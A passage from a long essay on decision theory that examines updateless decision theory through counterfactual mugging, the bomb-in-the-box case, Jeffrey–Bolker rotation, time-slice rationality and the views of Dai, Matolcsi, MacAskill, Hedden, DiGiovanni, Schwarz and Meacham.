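Dai reaches this view by worrying about arbitrariness. An agent's weights before it observes anything ought to represent total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information. One popular proposal treats the history of the world as the output of a general-purpose computer running on random input. Such computers differ in which histories they produce easily, so anyone using the proposal has to pick one, and Dai asks where the information behind that choice came from. Evolution may have built useful expectations into our genes, but if we trust those because evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, we then have to ask what prior evolution started from. Arbitrary values are easier to accept than an arbitrary belief about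 which world is real, because people are more or less allowed to care about what they like. Dai concedes that this may only add another hard problem to those already grouped under "values".

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. On the caring reading, an agent cares nine times as much about what happens in the heads worlds as in the tails worlds. She can care this way without hoping that the coin lands heads. She simply prefers a dollar paid if it lands heads to a dollar paid if it lands tails. Her expected utility calculations come out as before, because they use probabilities only to weight utilities.

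In counterfactual mugging, still assigning heads a probability of one half after seeing tails looked like a mistake. It now looks harmless, because it means that the person facing Omega cares equally about the heads worlds and the tails worlds. She learns from seeing tails which entry of her policy to carry out, but this gives her no reason to stop caring about the heads worlds. If she conditionalizes and then ranks her actions by the posterior, she has, on this reading, changed her values and now cares only about the tails worlds, so it is no surprise that she abandons her earlier plan. Dai regards ordinary expected utility maximization with Bayesian updating as an approximation to updateless decision theory that works in most situations.

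### Updating as indifference to other worlds

The comparison between updating and ceasing to care has an exact form. Suppose an agent keeps its prior but sets the utility of every world in which it doesn't observe x to zero. An action a then scores

Σ P(w) × U(w, a) = P(x) × E[U | x, a],

where the sum runs over the worlds w in which the agent observes x. If the agent's policy doesn't affect whether it observes x, then P(x) is the same for every action, and the ranking is exactly the one that an updateful agent would reach. In the mugging, paying scores 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × 0 = −$50, and refusing scores 0. A person who still gives heads a half, but is indifferent to what happens there, keeps her money just like a person who evaluates from the certainty of tails.

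Pseudo-Bayesian decision theory makes this a general rule. It ranks policies by the prior, but counts utility only in worlds where the version of the agent making the decision exists as a conscious observer. The rule has problems when the agent's policy can change which worlds contain that observer.

In one thought experiment, Omega wakes you in the year 2100 and hands you a button that will hurt you if you press it. Omega explains that it hands over the button only if humanity is flourishing and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that you would not. Suppose that the two fates were equally likely beforehand, Omega's predictions are wrong 1 per cent of the time, a flourishing humanity is worth 1,000, and the pain of pressing is worth −1.

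| | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity flourishes, given that you have the button | 99% | 1% |
| Expected utility under the posterior | 989 | 10 |
| Score if only worlds where you have the button count | 494.5 | 5 |
| Expected utility under the prior | 499.5 | 500 |

A person who ranks policies by the posterior presses the button, as though she could save humanity by hurting herself. But humanity had an even chance of survival whatever her policy was, and her policy only affects what happens when Omega hands her the button. The indifferent agent makes the same mistake, because its scores are half the posterior ones. Evaluating policies by the full prior gives the right answer.

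This is a reason not to rank by the posterior, but it isn't a reason to have only a prior. An updateless agent who keeps ordinary posteriors also leaves the button alone, and she can correctly add that humanity has almost certainly died out.

Indifference also differs from ordinary updating in needing a fixed zero for utility. Suppose one policy leads to the observation in 60 per cent of worlds and yields a utility of 1 there, while another leads to it in 20 per cent and yields 2. The indifferent agent scores them at 0.6 and 0.4 and prefers the first. Subtracting 1.5 from every utility normally leaves preferences unchanged, but here it changes the scores to −0.3 and +0.1 and reverses the preference. On either scale, posterior expected utility favours the second policy. So if updating is indifference, the agent has to decide how good a life in this world is compared with a world that lacks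 this observer, which ordinary Bayesian updating never requires.

An agent could also care about the other worlds, but less than she cares about her own. If she multiplies the value of whatever happens after heads by some fraction, she will pay Omega $100 for a chance of $10,000 as long as the fraction is above 1 per cent. If Omega offers only $101, the fraction has to be above 99 per cent. So on the caring reading, being updateless can be a matter of degree.

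### Splitting a preference into probability and utility

Choices alone often can't show where an agent's beliefs end and its values begin, so treating what looks like a belief as part of its values may be less far-fetched than it seems. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. In the table, each entry in the weighted columns is a utility multiplied by the probability of the world it belongs to.

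| Description | World | Probability | Utility if she carries it | Utility if she leaves it | Weighted, carry | Weighted, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rain | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A | Dry | 0.5 | 9 | 12 | 4.5 | 6 |
| B | Rain | 0.25 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | Dry | 0.75 | 6 | 8 | 4.5 | 6 |

Description B halves the probability of rain and doubles the utilities in the rain world. It multiplies the probability of dry weather by 1.5 and divides the utilities there by 1.5. Both descriptions give carrying the umbrella an expected utility of 7.5 and leaving it 6. She could think rain is as likely as not, or she could think it less likely but care more about how she fares in it. As long as her options don't affect the weather, any other choice she faced would also come out the same under both descriptions if we rescaled its utilities in the same way.

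We might try to tell the descriptions apart by asking her whether, with the umbrella already in her hand, she would rather hear that the day will be dry or that it will rain. Under description A, she would rather hear that it will be dry, because dry weather is worth 9 and rain 6. Under description B, she would rather hear that it will rain. Her preference therefore rules out one of the descriptions.

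They don't rule out every alternative, though, and Jeffrey–Bolker rotation shows how much freedom remains. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who developed a decision theory in which agents rank propositions, including propositions about their own acts, by how good it would be if they were true. Represent each proposition A by an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability P(A) and whose vertical length is P(A) times its utility V(A). The slope of the arrow is then the utility of the proposition. If we turn every arrow through the same angle, the order of the slopes stays the same so long as no arrow crosses the vertical, but the horizontal lengths change, and with them the probabilities. With utility measured so that the average over all worlds is zero, and rescaled after the turn, the new values are

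P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cV(A)) and V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + cV(A)),

where c depends on the angle. Suppose a person gives equal probability to winning, worth +1, and losing, worth −1. With c = 0.2, she becomes a person who is 60 per cent confident of winning, values a win at about 0.83 and values a loss at −1.25. She still prefers winning to not knowing and not knowing to losing.

So even a complete ranking of propositions may not fix an agent's probabilities. The rotation works only if 1 + cV(A) is always positive. If the agent's utilities are unbounded both above and below, no c other than zero meets this condition, so the split between probability and utility is unique. For other agents, neither quantity is more basic. But they can't choose the two independently, because once their preferences and one of the two are fixed, the other has to fit.

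This supports the caring reading more than it supports the claim that a prior is all an agent needs. If an agent's preferences don't determine its posterior, they don't determine its prior either. Some people who work on updateless decision theory accept this and drop probabilities altogether. They keep only a utility function over combined outcomes, where a combined outcome is everything that would happen across all the branches.

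### Matolcsi on ordinary and exotic questions

We could still determine the split if we found a prize worth the same in every world and observed the odds at which people bet for it. David Matolcsi considers several prizes in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026). Money is a poor choice because a person may prefer one dollar if there is no hyperinflation to ten dollars if there is, only because the ten dollars would buy almost nothing. Chocolate avoids that problem, but in puzzles about copying or memory loss, such as Sleeping Beauty, the odds people accept depend on how much they value repeating an experience they have forgotten.

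Matolcsi finds the cleanest prize to be a happy planet so far away that nothing on Earth affects it. For him, hyperinflation has a probability of 10 per cent if he doesn't mind whether the planet appears if there is hyperinflation or if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.10. This works well for rain and inflation. But if the question is whether we are living in a simulation, he has to ask whether the planet would appear inside or outside it. If the question is how many alien civilizations exist, another happy planet might be worth less in a universe that already has plenty.

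He doesn't think a formal prior can rescue the concept either. The usual candidate is Solomonoff induction, which gives more prior weight to shorter computer programs that could have produced our observations. Like Dai, he objects that the choice of computer is arbitrary. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room can always find a computer on which that is a reasonable estimate. Simulations make the problem worse. He argues that a spacefaring civilization would have so much energy that even a one-in-a-billion chance of it spending a billionth of that energy on simulating people like us would make most such people simulated. His estimate of the chance of rain when he steps outside would then depend mostly on what he thinks the simulators are doing.

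Matolcsi nevertheless keeps probabilities for everyday questions such as rain and inflation. He treats them as bets on distant planets, made on the assumption that the world is material and that we are not in a simulation. These probabilities are useful because he can reuse them. For example, the same estimate of rain helps him decide whether to take an umbrella, wear a jacket or invest in farmland. For exotic questions, he declines to give a probability and asks what the bet is, or which action someone has to choose.

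The umbrella and farmland examples pose a problem for the view that an updateless agent has no use for posteriors. A table of responses needs a separate entry for each decision, whereas the agent can use one posterior for all of them, including decisions it hadn't thought of when it ranked its policies. In principle the posterior adds nothing to the prior, but it can still be worth computing, just as a map can be worth drawing even though it adds nothing to the survey data behind it.

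For exotic questions, Matolcsi replaces credences about where he is with weights on worlds and on moments within them. He judges a decision by adding up its consequences across all these worlds, together with those of every decision logically linked to it. Suppose that one unsimulated person and 999 simulated copies all decide alike, and that some act does 10,000 units of good outside the simulations and 1 unit of harm to each copy. With equal weights, the total is 10,000 − 999 = 9,001, so the act is worth doing. None of them first needs to work out how likely he is to be the unsimulated one.

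Matolcsi considers whether these weights might measure how real each moment is, with moments that are simpler to describe having more "reality fluid", but he doesn't believe in reality fluid. If the far side of his room had hardly any, he would notice nothing when he walked over there, so he can't see what could count as evidence. The idea also has the silly consequence that a civilization could make its own moments more real by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe, because that would make them easier to describe. He prefers to say that the weights are how much he cares about each moment, so he doesn't have to give a civilization extra weight for its obelisk. But he then has little reason to favour simplicity. He finds it about as compelling to rank universes by how dramatic they are, and to give half the weight to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next and so on.

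In the last post of the sequence, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he describes himself as a moral non-realist, someone who thinks there is no objective morality, though he still regards some ways of making moral decisions as better than others by his own values. According to a comment on the post, happiness normally belongs in the utility function and simplicity in the weighting. This is a sensible convention, but nothing about how an agent chooses requires it. Someone who counted happy moments more heavily in the weighting, and adjusted the utilities to compensate, would act in exactly the same way.

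### Surprise, anticipation and prediction

If probabilities measure how much people care about each possible world, nothing obvious stops them from caring only about worlds where everything goes well for them. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* raised this objection and asked whether the difference between a creationist and a rational atheist would then be a matter of taste. Dai replied that people can't choose their weights for comfort, because the weights have to reflect what they actually care about. He asked whether someone convinced that all possible worlds are real would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, they presumably already cared more about simple worlds.

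On the caring reading, a person can also be mistaken in the beliefs he draws from his starting weights, though the weights themselves can't be corrected. Suppose someone thinks a coin is fair because most coins are, without noticing that the person tossing it had reason to choose a biased one. He has drawn the wrong conclusion from his own weights, and an argument could correct him.

The objector had a better point about experience. When he was younger, he tried wishful thinking and experienced failure, which he took as evidence that he would experience failure again. On the caring reading, worlds in which wishes come true are as real as ours and he just cares less about them, which doesn't obviously give him any reason to expect to fail again. Someone replied that this expectation might be how it feels from the inside to be an algorithm that cares more about simple worlds. That may be right,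 but it only redescribes the expectation and doesn't explain why his expectations keep coming true, which is what the objector wanted to know.

Matolcsi's answer is more practical. He says that anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences, which is useful if the event happens and wasted if it doesn't. Being surprised means ending up in a situation one didn't plan for, having bet one's time on something else. Anticipation and surprise are therefore bets like any others, and an agent can choose its bets without a posterior.

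An updateless agent's best choices about how to spend time still follow the posterior. Suppose the doctor can spend an hour preparing in case a patient who tests positive is ill, and this saves her *h* hours later if he is. Under her prior, the policy of preparing after a positive result saves an expected 0.009*h* − 0.0585 hours, so it is worthwhile when *h* is above 6.5. Preparing for an untested patient is worthwhile only when *h* is above 100. Her preparations therefore change after a positive test just as they would if her credence had risen from 1 per cent to 15.4 per cent.

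Time spent on planning is also a poor measure of what people expect, because it depends on the stakes. A family may rehearse its escape from a house fire and never think about junk mail, even though only the fire would surprise them. Nobody plans for the exact number plate of the next car to pass or is surprised by it. These examples support a commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept*, who objected that winning hypothetical bets and measuring how likely something is are different ideas, even if they produce the same numbers.

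Calibration is harder still for the caring reading. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Someone with only a prior can explain why she makes such forecasts, since a policy of stating posteriors can win the best score, as it did for the AI in Dai's urn example. But suppose two forecasters with different weights keep records in the same town, and only one is calibrated. The difference lies in how often it rained there, which doesn't depend on how much either of them cares about various possible worlds. Someone who instead thinks of her prior as ordinary beliefs, and of observations as an index, can say that one forecaster started with better beliefs or made better use of her observations.

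She still has to use them, however. For an agent without a stored table, that means computing everything in a posterior except the final division. An agent also faces uncertainty about things other than which world it is in. There is no possible world where the ten-thousandth digit of pi is different, so nobody can care more about some such worlds than about others. At least one defender of the caring reading therefore keeps ordinary probabilities for mathematical questions. An agent that calculates the digit can go from giving 7 a one-in-ten chance to being sure of it, which is an ordinary change of belief even on his account.

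## The view that choices should follow current beliefs

Critics of updateless evaluation think that once the person facing Omega has seen the coin land tails, she should stop considering heads, because her choice can now only determine whether she loses $100. They compare her to someone who has just calculated that a digit of pi is 7 and has no reason to keep considering what would happen if it were 3.

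These critics can grant that her posterior is accurate. They object that she ranks her options without using it. A person's beliefs are supposed to fit her actions to the world she is in, and she no longer thinks she might be in a world where the coin landed heads. She can say that her earlier self would have approved of paying, but she can't name anything that will go better because she paid.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns this thought into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each action would bring her, she should take the action with the highest utility, which she can find without expected utility theory. MacAskill's target was functional decision theory, but paying Omega also violates the principle, as does leaving the $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb. Some Bayesians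 hold that nobody should be fully certain of any fact about the world. MacAskill replies that a person has a credence of 1 in whatever is part of her evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty anyway.

### The bomb in the open box

MacAskill's own example has higher stakes. You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict which you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and left it empty if she predicted Left. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take Right, so she put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

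To put values on the choices, suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing $10 million. Suppose also that the simulated you faced a bomb and a note just like yours, and that anyone who finds Left empty takes it and pays nothing.

| Standpoint | Take Left on seeing the bomb | Take Right on seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior, with the bomb in view | −$10,000,000 | −$100 |
| Prior, before the prediction | about −$10⁻¹⁷ | about −$100 |

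Under the prior, people who would take Left see a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake. If death is as bad as losing $10 million, their expected loss is a hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar. People who would take Right almost always see a bomb and pay. Taking Left is the better policy until death is as bad as losing about $10²⁶. As in transparent Newcomb, the policy matters because it changes what people are likely to see.

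Of a trillion trillion people disposed to take Left, then, about one burns and the rest save $100 each. Defenders of taking Left compare the one who burns to a gambler who loses a bet at very favorable odds and then complains that it was irrational. But the gambler has already lost, whereas the person in front of the boxes can still take Right.

Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, answered in the comments on MacAskill's post that taking Left is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across that whole arrangement. This clarifies what an updateless agent maximizes, but it doesn't give someone who already sees the bomb a reason to maximize the same thing.

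MacAskill had seen an earlier version of this reply and thought it proved too much. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He thought expected utility under the prior favoured avocado. Demski pointed out that the best policy under the prior is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Demski is right, for the same reason that the updateless doctor treats only patients who test positive. The sandwich case is therefore not an objection to updateless evaluation, though the bomb case still is.

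Some of the horror of taking Left may come from doubt about the predictor. Her record might be bogus, and she might place bombs by tossing a coin. If the prior chance of this were more than about 1 in 50,000, the policy of taking Left would cost more than $100 on average, and even an updateless agent would pay for Right. Few people could honestly put the chance of such a fraud lower than that.

### One person as several decision-makers

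*Time-Slice Rationality* (Hedden, 2015) offers a reason for the person facing Omega not to honour the deal now, even if she would have signed up for it before the toss. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. Hedden argues that, when we judge rationality, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of two people. He argues this partly because of puzzle cases in which it is unclear whether a later person is the same as an earlier one, and partly because he accepts a moderate internalism, the view that what is rational for you depends on your own perspective.

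In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on the subject, Lenman picks out two central claims. The first, Synchronicity, is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second, Impartiality, is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times affect how you ought to be now only in the way that your beliefs about other people's attitudes do.

On this view, conditionalization can't be a basic rule, because it ties new credences to old ones. In the same paper, Hedden replaces it with a rule that your degrees of belief should be those that your current evidence supports. In ordinary cases the two rules can give the same credence. If a doctor has a positive test result and knows how common the disease is, her evidence still supports a credence of 15.4 per cent.

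Anthony DiGiovanni uses Hedden's thesis to argue against both dynamic consistency and updatelessness. He treats "0-you", who thinks about transparent Newcomb beforehand, and "1-you", who sees the boxes, as separate decision-makers who share values but have different evidence. Together they may end up with less than they could have had. But he argues that neither chose the whole sequence of actions, so 1-you has no duty to make it turn out well.

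DiGiovanni grants that 0-you should bind 1-you to take one box if 0-you can. But intending it is not enough, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige everyone else to follow it. People do get their future selves to go to the gym or keep a friend's secret, but only because the later self has some inclination to go along, such as a conscience that makes telling the secret unpleasant. DiGiovanni can't imagine feeling worse about taking both boxes once he sees the money there. 1-you also wants the million, but that is no reason to take one box, since 1-you can't make the million any more likely to be there. If someone says that 1-you is choosing a policy, and that taking one box is the best policy, he answers that it is best only under the prior, which is the point in dispute.

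DiGiovanni makes a similar reply about Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him once you reach the city. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked why you shouldn't just pay, if in the desert you would have set up a costly device to force yourself to. DiGiovanni imagines that your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you in the city, and that the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to do it, since you are already safe.

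The comparison with other people also weakens arguments that appeal to losses over time. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen, who is 25 per cent confident of rain while his wife is 50 per cent confident. He bets a bookmaker $3 against $1 that it will stay dry, and she bets $2 against $2 that it will rain. Each bet is fair by the bettor's own beliefs, yet the couple loses $1 whatever the weather. Christensen concludes that if this loss doesn't oblige spouses to agree, a similar loss doesn't oblige one person to agree with her earlier self. Easwaran and Stern think the obligation depends on whether the parties share the relevant value and can coordinate. A person's earlier and later selves usually meet both conditions. The person facing Omega shares a bank account with her earlier self, but in Nesov's version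 of the puzzle the two have no chance to coordinate.

None of this shows that 1-you should rank actions by the posterior. Synchronicity rules out duties to an earlier self, but an updateless agent need not claim to have any. Meacham's ur-priors, for instance, don't depend on what anyone believed yesterday, so a time-slice can consult them now. To rule this out, DiGiovanni needs his further premise that an agent succeeds or fails by the standard of what she currently knows. People who pay Omega reject that premise, and it doesn't follow from time-slice rationality.

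### Useful dispositions and rational acts

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reaches the same verdicts without dividing people into time-slices. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he allows that it can be useful to be the sort of person who does something irrational. Suppose someone can ruin you by revealing an indiscretion and demands $1 for silence, and you know that you will never be in such a position again. Blackmailers will rarely target people they can identify as refusers, so it is useful to be one. Schwarz still thinks you would be insane not to pay the dollar, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

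Among people who have received a demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. If we also count how often people receive demands, refusers may do better. Schwarz compares this second calculation to the task of an engineer who wants to build an agent that will do well over its lifetime. The best design would depend on the agent's surroundings, because someone might set out to punish agents for following functional decision theory. The engineer could also change what the agent wants instead of its decision rule, since an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse blackmail even if it maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way.

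MacAskill makes a similar distinction with chess. A player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but someone who thought about nothing else would play badly, so good players follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. He proposes that we judge acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own expected utility. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even if it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates. Cooperating would be an irrational act that comes from a disposition it is rational to have, so he doesn't think any one thing is both rational and irrational.

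This is consistent, but it puts the agent in an odd position. Nobody can be reliably disposed to refuse blackmail and also pay when it comes. If she acquires the disposition because it is rational to have, Schwarz and MacAskill must say that she acts irrationally when she refuses. An updateless theorist can avoid calling the disposition rational and the act irrational by judging the act as part of the policy. However, this doesn't refute those who accept both verdicts. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

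### Losses that binding would prevent

Defenders of standard decision theory can also try to explain away the money that its followers lose. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) do this with a story, retold by Meacham, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last. He offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave Eden, an outcome worth −10 to her.

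One more piece can never turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. Eve is better off accepting each piece, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would keep her home and almost all of the apple. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that she isn't irrational, and that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham uses the name "Binding Principle" for the general claim that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

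The Binding Principle would excuse a great deal. In one of Meacham's examples, the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential decision theorist bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and lose $1 than $2. She can expect to lose $7 over the series, whereas she could have expected to win $7 by always betting on the Yankees. Since she would have bound herself to bet on the Yankees before hearing the predictions, the loss does not count against her theory under the Binding Principle.

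Meacham rejects the principle because an agent with a binding option faces a different problem from an agent without one. A rule's good results in the first problem don't excuse its bad results in the second. As a comparison, he describes a man trying to escape Death, who will be waiting in whichever of two cities he predicted the man would visit. If the man could choose by a coin toss that Death can't predict, his chance of survival would rise from almost nothing to a half, but this doesn't help him if he has no coin. Omniscience would help too, but that doesn't excuse a decision rule for giving bad results to people who aren't omniscient.

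A more reasonable principle is that it would be unfair to blame one rule for a loss that no rule could avoid without binding anyone. But Meacham's cohesive decision theory does avoid these losses without binding anyone, so this principle doesn't excuse the standard theories. His argument seems right, but it shows only that the losses count against a theory, not how much, and he accepts that standard decision theory might still be the best overall. DiGiovanni can also resist the argument, since he thinks no single decision-maker was responsible for avoiding those losses.

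### Values tied to one's own location

Dai thinks one version of the bomb argument succeeds, at least for human beings. In a comment on MacAskill's post, he first asks what the simulated you saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken it, as anyone would. In that case, a bomb appears only when the predictor makes a mistake, regardless of how you would respond to the bomb, so updateless decision theory also implies that you should pay for Right.

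If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares literally only about herself, she can reason that if she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is the real person, taking Left will burn her, so she takes Right. Dai's theory can't reproduce this reasoning because its utility function applies to whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person is "me". An agent following the theory may care about some of its copies more than others, but it has to fix those weights in advance and can't change them when it finds out which copy it is.

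People seem to have values with such a pointer, which would help explain why they are reluctant to pay Omega. Before the toss, a woman can think of the person who will see heads and the person who will see tails as equally herself. After tails, "me" refers to the one Omega is asking for $100, and the $10,000 would have gone to someone she will never be. If she refuses, she may just be selfish in a way that updateless theories rule out from the start, rather than mistaken about probability. Dai thinks it is an open question what to do about such values in humans, though he sees little sense in giving them to an AI.

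This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose Omega makes its offer to a charity's treasurer, who cares only about the charity's work and not about who does it. If she ranks actions by her posterior, she gives heads a probability of 0 and still refuses to pay. Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep the $100, even though she has no selfish values to protect.

### Whether the agent would have bound herself

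Updateless theorists have a reply even to the selfish person facing the bomb. Before she opened her eyes, she would have chosen to bind herself to take Left, so taking Right only shows that she failed to make a useful commitment. When a commenter put this to Dai, he agreed, but added that she could say she had made no such commitment and that, given her values, taking Right was now rational. He wasn't sure how to answer her without showing that her values were somehow wrong.

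A related reply concerns agents that can rewrite their own decision procedures. If such an agent ranks actions by its current beliefs, and learns of Omega's offer before the toss and before Omega makes its prediction, it will rewrite itself to pay, because the deal is still a good one at that point. Judging by its current beliefs thus leads it to replace that way of judging. An agent that already ranks policies by the same prior has no reason to make this change. Dai thinks values tied to one's location are unstable in the same way, because anyone who could modify herself would have an incentive to remove them.

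Instability is a real drawback, but the argument supports less than updateless theorists need. An agent that first gains the power to rewrite itself after seeing tails will keep its $100 and commit itself only about future coins. It then has a reason to act on the beliefs it had when it rewrote itself, but not on a prior from before it had learned anything. DiGiovanni accepts that convincing yourself of updatelessness may be reasonable in advance. He worries about people who extend the idea to cases where no earlier self existed to make a commitment, or who mistake an intention for a commitment and so accept the drawbacks of commitment without getting its benefits.

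*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) offers a compromise that keeps the updateless verdicts but attributes them to something like "cooperating with your past self", which it treats as separate from decision theory. Someone could then agree with MacAskill about which action has the highest expected utility and still pay Omega, much as people keep inconvenient promises. Whether they owe their past self this cooperation would remain in dispute. On Hedden's view, they would owe their past self no more cooperation than they owe anyone else who shares their values.

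### Rational belief and past belief

Schwarz thinks people should pay blackmailers, but he disagrees with Hedden. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that what you should believe now can depend on what you believed earlier, and not only on your present evidence. In his first example, on Monday you start building a duplicate of your brain in a vat, confident that you are not a brain in a vat yourself. On Friday you switch it on. It has the same experiences and apparent memories as you, so on common assumptions about evidence, your evidence no longer favours being the builder over being the duplicate. If your beliefs had to match your present evidence, you would now be about 50 per cent confident that you were the brain in the vat.

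Schwarz says you should stay confident that you aren't the duplicate. You knew on Monday that you would have a duplicate by Friday, and that gave you no reason for doubt. If you become unsure now, you can no longer be confident that you were ever a child, so your beliefs predictably become less accurate. You could also lose money. In a version where you duplicate your whole body and its surroundings, you might pay $0.90 on Monday for a ticket worth $1 if you ever went to school, then sell it back for $0.60 once you were unsure, losing 30 cents for certain. And if a lump in your neck might be cancer, you could become confident that yours is harmless by having someone make a hundred copies of you with harmless lumps, because you would then think you were one of the copies.

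A defender of present evidence might say that your real memories are part of your evidence and that the duplicate's false ones are not. Schwarz answers with a case that involves no false memories. A coin has a 99 per cent chance of landing heads. If it does, you wake in one of 100 rooms, and 99 copies of a man called Pedro wake in the others. If it lands tails, the rooms hold 99 copies of you and one Pedro. You find that you are not a Pedro. On the usual assumption that you are equally likely to be in any of the rooms, the probability that the coin landed heads and your room does not hold a Pedro is 0.99 × 0.01. The probability that it landed tails and your room does not hold a Pedro is 0.01 × 0.99. These are equal, so your evidence supports a credence of one half in heads. Schwarz thinks you should stay at 99 per cent, because you have learned nothing that you would earlier have counted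 as evidence about the coin.

Schwarz also has a more everyday objection to time-slice rationality. If you watch someone put two apples in an empty box and then take one out, you should believe that one is left. You can get this right only by keeping the earlier information and revising it. Hedden asks why your own previous credences should carry more authority than anyone else's. Schwarz replies that rules such as conditionalization govern how a state of mind should change, and don't require you to look up your old credences and decide to adopt them. Podgorski (2016) had already defended norms on processes against Hedden in *A Reply to the Synchronist*. Hedden's *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* answered that there may be such norms, but only as consequences of more basic ones about single moments. Schwarz finds it hard to see how that could work. A creature made of one-second slices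 of different rational people might be coherent at every moment, but we wouldn't recognize it as an agent.

If Schwarz is right, DiGiovanni can't rely on the general claim that your earlier states of mind don't directly affect what is rational for you now, and would need a separate argument about choice.

This supports updateless evaluation less than it may seem to. The belief you keep on Friday is still a current belief, and you refuse to sell the ticket for $0.60 because you are *now* sure that you went to school. Under Schwarz's rule, you keep a belief in the face of news only if you would earlier have considered that news irrelevant to it. Seeing a coin land tails is relevant to whether it landed heads, so the person facing Omega should drop her credence in heads from a half to 0. His rule starts from the old credence and replaces it with the new one, but an updateless agent has to keep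 using the old credence to rank its policies.

His argument about money doesn't carry over either. He assumes that a rational person who cares only about her wealth won't knowingly make avoidable transactions that are guaranteed to reduce it. Someone who sells back her ticket after buying it violates this premise, since she is certain to lose 30 cents. But refusing to pay Omega leaves a person with what she started with, whichever way the coin lands. She has missed a very good gamble, but that doesn't violate Schwarz's premise.

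## Whether choices reveal posterior beliefs

The person who pays Omega says she is certain that the coin landed tails. Someone who distrusts such reports could try to infer her beliefs from her choices instead. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that a person whose choices meet certain conditions acts as though she were maximizing expected utility, and he took the probabilities in that calculation to be her beliefs. The economist Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, calls such formulas "merely convenient mathematical stand-ins" for a person's preferences. If beliefs are whatever best explains choices, an agent that never ranks its options by a posterior may not have one.

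*The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* applies similar reasoning to organisms. Natural selection works on an organism's policy for responding to signals from its environment. The policy that produces the most offspring on average assigns to each signal the action with the highest expected number of offspring given that signal. An organism with this policy behaves as if it had beliefs and updated them by conditionalization, whatever its internal processes are.

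This argument starts from policies, as an updateless agent does, and derives posteriors from them. It works as long as the response to one signal does not affect what happens after another. Suppose predators could tell which animals would fight to the death when cornered, and left those animals alone. Selection could then favour fighting even if fighting is the worst thing a cornered animal can do. A biologist who inferred the animal's beliefs from its decision to fight would wrongly conclude that it expected to win.

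### Misreading the payment to Omega

An observer could make the same mistake about the person who pays Omega. He sees her hand over $100 after tails and treats this as buying a ticket that pays $10,000 if the coin landed heads. Nobody whose credence in heads was below 1 per cent would buy that ticket, so he concludes that she is at most 99 per cent sure of tails.

To get a better estimate, the observer finds out the most she would pay. Under her prior, handing over *c* dollars when asked is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × *c*, so she would pay anything up to $10,000. Only someone certain of winning would pay that much for a $10,000 prize, so he now concludes that she is certain the coin landed heads. If she had thought heads 60 per cent likely before the toss, she would have paid up to $15,000, and his method would have given her a credence of 150 per cent in heads.

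A more careful observer notices that she loses money only after tails and gains it only after heads. When Omega asks for $10,000, he treats the deal as a bet at even odds and concludes that she assigns each side of the coin a probability of one half, which is her prior. Neither observer has discovered her posterior belief, which is certainty that the coin landed tails.

### The conditions behind Bayes' rule

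Choices are a better guide to beliefs in ordinary cases. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms about choice before and after learning. The result relies on dynamic consistency and consequentialism. In the study of decision trees, consequentialism means that choice after learning depends only on outcomes that are still possible, and is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name.

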